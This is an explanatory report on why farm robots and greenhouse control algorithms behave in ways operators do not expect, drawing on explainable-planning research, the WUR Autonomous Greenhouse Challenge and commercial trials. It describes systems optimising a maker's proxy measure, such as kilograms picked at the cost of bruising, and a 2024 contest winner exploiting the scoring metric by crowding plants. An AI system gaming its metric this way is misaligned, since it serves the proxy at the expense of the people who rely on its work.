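| A misleading cue | Most ripe apples in the training pictures were in shade, so the software treats shade as a sign of ripeness | Retrain with better pictures |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The training orchard grew a variety that stays pale when ripe, and this farm grows a red one | Keep the robot out of this block until it has been retrained |

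In all four cases, the operator sees red apples on the tree and pale ones in the bin. Even a good day's picking may not reveal the cause, because a robot that has learned to treat shade as a sign of ripeness will pick well wherever the ripe fruit happens to be in the shade.

A difference between the robot's goal and the farmer's can be particularly hard to notice because the robot scores well on the measure used to train it. Suppose careful picking yields 100 kg of fruit an hour with 2% bruised, and fast picking yields 115 kg with 20% bruised. A company that scores the robot by kilograms picked will train it to pick fast. If sound fruit sells for $1 a kilogram and bruised fruit for $0.20, careful picking earns the farmer $98.40 an hour and fast picking $96.60. The company may have chosen kilograms only because they are easy to measure, so even a mismatch in goals is weak evidence of bad motives.

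### Legibility, explicability and predictability

Roboticists have tried to define surprising behaviour precisely enough for a robot to avoid it. Their definitions all depend on the operator's mental model of the machine.

Motion is *legible* if someone watching can quickly work out its goal. When two apples hang side by side, a robot arm reaching for the left one is more legible if it first swings a little wide to the left, even though a straight reach would be shorter. This shows the operator which apple comes next, but not why the robot chose it.

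A plan is *explicable* if it is close to a plan the operator expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) balances this closeness against efficiency. The robot looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′),

where π′ is the plan the person expects, dist is the difference between the two plans, and α is the weight given to that difference. If α is zero, the robot ignores expectations. If α is very large, it does what the person expects at almost any cost.

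A measure of how far a robot's plan differs from the one people expected has to reflect what they find odd. In *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people score a robot's plans, and a statistical model learns how their scores depend on measurable differences from the plans they expected. Before carrying out a new plan, the robot can then estimate how strange it will look.

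*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a plan as more predictable when the actions so far leave fewer ways of finishing it. A robotic picker that works along a row from one end is predictable. If it takes three apples from scattered branches, there may be a sensible reason for each choice, but the operator can't guess where the arm will go next. Someone about to walk into the row needs to predict the arm's movement more than they need a good reason for the last pick.

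### Explaining a plan with the fewest facts

A robot can also keep a plan that surprises the operator and explain it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats explanation as correcting the operator's mental model so that the plan looks like the best one available.

Suppose the fruit picker is working on a tree where a loose trellis wire blocks its arm. The operator doesn't know about the wire.

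| Picking order | Time in the operator's model | Time in the robot's model | Operator's model after hearing about the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (p, q, r) | 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Chosen (x, y, z) | 70 seconds | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

At first the robot seems to the operator to be wasting 10 seconds, although its order is 20 seconds faster than the expected one. Once the operator knows about the wire, the chosen order is faster in both models. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) calls the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a *minimal complete explanation*. Here the only correction needed is the fact about the wire. The two models may also differ about the battery or the weight of the crates, but the operator doesn't need to hear about those.

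The shortest explanation may fail once the operator learns more. Suppose the operator thinks a third picking order takes 80 seconds, but doesn't know that someone has pruned that side of the tree, which saves 15 seconds, or that a crate is in the way, which adds 10. The true time is 75 seconds, and the robot's choice is still the best. But if the operator has heard only about the wire and then notices the pruning, the third order seems to take 65 seconds and the robot's choice looks wrong again. Mentioning the crate as well as the wire prevents this, because the third order then seems to take 90 seconds, or 75 once the operator notices the pruning.

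Researchers call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true fact can overturn it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) compares several kinds of explanation, from listing every difference between the models to giving only the essential ones. People in its study remotely supervised a robot in a changing environment they could not fully see, much as a remote farm operator does. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), studies with map displays found that people understood such explanations and thought them necessary.

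There may also be several shortest explanations. If a low branch added another 15 seconds to the expected order, mentioning either the branch or the wire would be enough. The two explanations are mathematically equal, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value equivalent explanations differently. A farmer might prefer to hear about the wire, which is easier to fix.

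The method is harder to use on a farm than in this example. It originally assumed that the robot has access to the operator's mental model, but an owner and a seasonal worker may expect different things from the same machine. The method also requires both models to use the same measure of a good plan. If the operator cares about bruising and the robot is minimising time, information about the wire will not address the operator's concern.

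The robot's model may be wrong too. If its camera has mistaken a shadow for a wire, the explanation will lead the operator to accept the mistake. The operator should therefore go and check whether the wire is there. An accurate explanation can also expose a fault. If the robot reported that it had classed the pale apples as ripe because they were in shade, the operator would know at once that something was wrong.

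Model reconciliation methods need an explicit list of facts and actions, which a robot with learned behaviour may not have. Software trained on pictures, for example, may steer a robot's arm around wires without storing any statement that a wire is there. Model reconciliation therefore works better for robots that learn to recognise objects but plan with explicit rules than for robots that learn the whole task.

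### What algorithms did differently in the greenhouse

The best-documented contest between algorithms and expert growers is WUR's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which began in 2018. Teams write software to run identical 96-square-metre greenhouse compartments, including their heating, lamps, ventilation and watering. In 2018 and 2020, Dutch growers ran one compartment for comparison. In 2024 the comparison was an algorithm written by the organisers, so that year's result compares algorithms only with each other.

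| Year and crop | Winner's net profit | Comparison's net profit | What the winner did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumbers | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 (growers) | Used more lamp light from the start |
| 2020, cherry tomatoes | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 (growers) | Used much less heat |
| 2024, dwarf tomatoes | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 (organisers' algorithm) | Kept the plants crowded |

In *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*, Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) explain that the growers held back on artificial light early in the 2018 season to prepare their plants for autumn. The winning team, Sonoma, did the opposite. It spent €2.08 more per square metre on electricity than the growers, but its income was €5.66 higher. The growers' crop looked better by some traditional signs, losing the fewest young fruits and, for most of the season,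 producing the most cucumber per unit of light. A grower who judged Sonoma's crop by those signs might have intervened and reduced its profit.

Other unusual strategies failed. One team kept its greenhouse very warm and, early on, ran the lamps while screening out daylight. It also had technical faults and several days with very little water, and made only €7.38. Another team grew the most fruit per square metre with little light and low temperatures. It lost many of the young fruits and made €15.10. Four of the five algorithms earned less than the growers, so a grower surprised by an algorithm's decisions in 2018 would usually have been right to worry.

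Sonoma's success did not come from learning alone. The season was too short for its software to learn continuously, so the team relied on a policy written by hand.

All five teams made more profit than the growers in 2020, but the lowest-placed team's margin was only €0.09 per square metre. With one compartment per team, a margin that small could easily be chance. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) gives costs and incomes that do not add up to its published profits, but the growers come last whether the published profits are used or recalculated. The winner used 12.9 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with the growers' 33.0, partly by tolerating humid air and ventilating less.

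The 2024 contest comes closest to Devitt's example, because the winning algorithm clearly departed from standard practice. Growers of potted plants normally move the pots apart when the leaves begin to overlap. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* that the winning team, IDEAS, used software that kept the pots close together until nearly seven weeks after planting. By then the plants were so tangled that staff had trouble separating them.

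This paid because the contest scored daily profit per square metre, which is roughly the profit per pot multiplied by the number of pots per square metre and divided by the number of days. IDEAS made €0.61 per pot with an average of 39.7 pots per square metre over 70 days, or about €0.35 a day (€0.34 with unrounded inputs). The organisers' algorithm made €0.38 per pot with 25.3 pots over 74 days, or €0.13. Yet a grower inspecting single plants would have seen a poor crop, because each IDEAS pot held only 219 grams of ripe fruit, the least of any team, compared with 275 grams for the organisers.

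This could be an improvement for someone growing tomatoes to eat, but not for someone selling the plants as ornaments. Buyers of dwarf tomato plants mostly want them as ornaments, but the organisers had no clear way to measure looks, so they scored the weight and quality of the ripe fruit instead. The teams therefore lost no points when crowding turned lower leaves yellow and made stems thin and unstable.

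### Decisions that people kept, and how growers reacted

People still made many of the decisions. In 2018, all but one team used rules from human experts to decide how to prune leaves. In 2020, every team kept people involved in its decisions. The 2024 teams could not access their software from 15 September until harvest, but greenhouse staff still moved the pots, picked the fruit, looked for pests and maintained the equipment.

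People overrode the 2024 algorithms three times. One team's software timed watering by weighing pots on a scale, and it stopped watering altogether because of confusion over how many pots belonged on the scale. The same team later brought its harvest forward because differences in how its camera showed red had distorted the software's estimate of ripeness. A second team harvested about ten days early for fear of whitefly damage, although WUR's pest experts did not consider the whitefly numbers risky. Its algorithm had no data on pests, so it could not have taken them into account.

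All six crops would have made more money if picked 5 to 11 days sooner. Cameras above the plants could not show how ripe the lower fruit was. The teams may also have waited deliberately, because the scoring penalized an early harvest more than a late one. A grower watching the software delay the harvest could not have told whether the delay was deliberate or due to poor information.

The contest measured profit, not trust, so evidence of growers' reactions has to come from elsewhere. In WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Maree, an organiser, suggests that good harvests from such extreme strategies may give growers more room to depart from their usual standards. Growers may not follow this advice.

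WUR's *For autonomous cultivation, you need not only data but also trust* (2025) describes a survey in which 137 growers were neutral to positive about autonomous growing. They saw dependence on technology and high costs as the main risks. In interviews, some vegetable growers feared that algorithms would replace the craft they loved, a fear that better results would not necessarily remove. The survey covered autonomous growing in general, so it does not show what growers do when software treats their own crop in a way they think is wrong.

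Humberto Rojas, a grower in Mexico, recalls in HortiDaily's *Regaining control through autonomous growing* that at first he kept checking the software's changes to the climate and found it hard to let go, but he soon came to trust it. The article promotes the product he uses, so it is unlikely to feature growers who gave up on it.

### When an update breaks the operator's mental model

An operator who has learned a machine's habits may have to relearn them after a software update. Suppose a robotic apple picker's old software misjudges ripeness only on shaded fruit, so the operator checks every shaded apple and corrects the errors. The new software is more accurate but makes some mistakes on unshaded fruit.

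| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Apples judged correctly | 900 | 940 |
| Errors on shaded fruit | 100 | 20 |
| Errors on sunlit fruit | 0 | 40 |
| Errors left after the operator checks the shaded fruit | 0 | 40 |

The software's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the combined accuracy of the operator and the software falls from 100% to 96% because the operator has not changed their behaviour.

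Researchers measure this with *backward compatibility*. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) defines it as the share of the old software's correct answers that the new software also gets right. Here it is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%. The other 40, which the new software gets wrong, are *negative flips*. An update can also change the reasons a system gives without changing its answers, and some researchers measure that separately. A farmer used to seeing one reason for a stop might then mistake a new reason for a new fault.

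Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising them during training. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an adjustable penalty that trades accuracy for compatibility. In its example, the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy relatively little, and later gains reduce it more. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in software that learns new categories of image, where protecting the old categories can leave the new ones poorly learned. A sprayer that learns to recognise a new weed could face the same trade-off between the new weed and the old ones.

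A maker could also tell operators what has changed, but it may not know. *A Case for Backward Compatibility* warns that developers often cannot summarise the differences between two versions in a way people can understand. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates and found no single warning sign that reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong. Some of the answers that became wrong were not among the old model's least confident.

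These studies did not test farm machinery, and a tractor's maker has a narrower range of tasks to test an update on than a language model's developer does. But a farmer has less opportunity to notice a change if the update arrives overnight and no one is in the cab. After an update, the operator should resume checking some of the work that the old version always did well. It would also help if makers let farmers postpone non-safety updates until the end of harvest.

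### Telling a good surprise from a fault

When a machine does something unexpected, the operator can first check any fact it gives as a reason, such as the wire. If there is no fact to check, or the operator still doubts the machine's method, the best evidence comes from trying it side by side with the usual one.

In an orchard, the operator could pair neighbouring rows and toss a coin to decide which row of each pair the robot picks in its own order. It would pick the other row in the conventional order. Without the coin toss, the robot's own order might always be used on the sunnier side of the pair. Comparing neighbouring rows also removes much of the effect of differences in soil and weather.

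Testing more pairs gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the robot's order gives 3% more sound fruit on average, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 12 pairs, the standard error is 6/√12, or about 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8% to 6.8%, so the robot's order could still be slightly worse. With 36 pairs, the interval narrows to between 1% and 5%, so the improvement is probably real.

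The choice of measurements matters as much as the number of rows. If the company trained the robot to maximise kilograms, counting only kilograms would repeat its mistake. The operator should also record picking time, bruising, broken branches and fruit left behind. Some bruises show only in storage, so it is worth keeping a few crates from each row for several weeks.

| Cause of the surprise | What the test would probably show |
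|---|---|
| A better method | The robot's way does at least as well on everything the farmer values |
| A different goal | It does better on the maker's measure and worse on another, such as bruising |
| A misleading cue | Its results change when the cue changes, for example when the same trees are in full sun |
| Unfamiliar conditions | It does badly in one variety, block or kind of weather and well elsewhere |

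To tell whether shade or apple variety is causing the robot's mistakes, the operator has to change one condition at a time. If the robot picks pale apples in the morning but red ones from the same trees after the shade has moved, shade is probably the cause. If it picks pale apples all day, but only from one variety, the variety is more likely to be the cause.

A commercial greenhouse trial in Ontario shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. Great Lakes Greenhouses ran some of its crops with software from Koidra and others with its own growers. *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025), Koidra's account of the project, reports that mini cucumbers planted on the same date yielded 15.9 kg per square metre under the software and 13.7 kg under the growers, a gain of 16%. The growers controlled the lighting for both crops.

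In a later trial, the software also controlled the lights, but its crop was planted about three weeks after the growers' crop and grew further into winter. It yielded 13% less (7.55 kg against 8.69 kg) with a third less light. Tran divides yield by light and concludes that the software did 29% better. This assumes that yield rises in proportion to light. If cucumbers use scarce light more efficiently, the later crop would have scored well on this measure whoever ran it. The 2018 contest gives another reason not to rely on this measure, because the growers there led on light efficiency for most of the season and still lost on profit.

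A separate measurement report on the later trial was less favourable, and Tran disputes its method. Agreeing on the method before planting might have prevented the dispute. IESO (2025), Ontario's electricity system operator, which helped fund the project, recommends settling baselines and seasonal adjustments when designing a pilot. Even the trial with matching dates compared only one zone with another, so a better zone could have produced some of the gain. Repeating the comparison across many rows reduces that risk.

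Side-by-side tests often miss rare harm. Koidra's software kept the vents slightly more closed than the growers did, which saved heat but could encourage disease by trapping moisture. Tran saw no outbreak linked to humidity, but if the practice caused an outbreak only one winter in five, a single winter's trial would miss it four times out of five. If a machine does something unexpected that could injure someone, such as a tractor passing unusually close to workers, the operator should stop it and leave the testing to the maker, away from people.

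### What predictable behaviour costs

Restricting machines to what operators expect would prevent many surprises, but it would lose some of the benefit of learning. In the orchard example, the expected order takes 90 seconds and the robot's order takes 70. Insisting on the expected order adds 20 seconds a tree, or about five and a half hours over 1,000 similar trees. A company that trained its robot to copy ordinary practice exactly could not learn from the robot that the practice was wasteful.

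Surprising behaviour can also waste the operator's time. If an odd picking order sends the operator on a 20-minute drive to see what is wrong, the trip takes as long as the robot saves on 60 trees. Constant surprises make faults harder to spot too, because the operator does not know what normal work looks like and can mistake a fault for another clever strategy.

There are often more efficient options than forcing the robot to conform. Telling the operator about the wire lets the robot keep the faster order. Moving the wire is better still, because the expected order then takes 60 seconds and is the fastest in both models. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) develops the idea of changing the workplace so that a robot's behaviour is easier to understand. A farmer could similarly prune trees or mark rows to suit a robotic picker, if the work were less trouble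 than the confusion it prevented.

Predictability matters most where people and machines share a space. Saving a few seconds is not worth leaving a worker unsure which way a tractor will turn. With picking order or plant spacing, however, a farmer can usually try a new method on a few rows and limit the loss if it fails.

Koidra built growers' rules and biological limits into its learning software to keep it from harming the crop. These limits are a sensible compromise, but they depend on the growers being right. A rule to space pots as soon as the leaves touch would have blocked the winning strategy in 2024. A maximum temperature, or a limit on how long plants may go without water, would have allowed that strategy and could have caught the algorithm that stopped watering.
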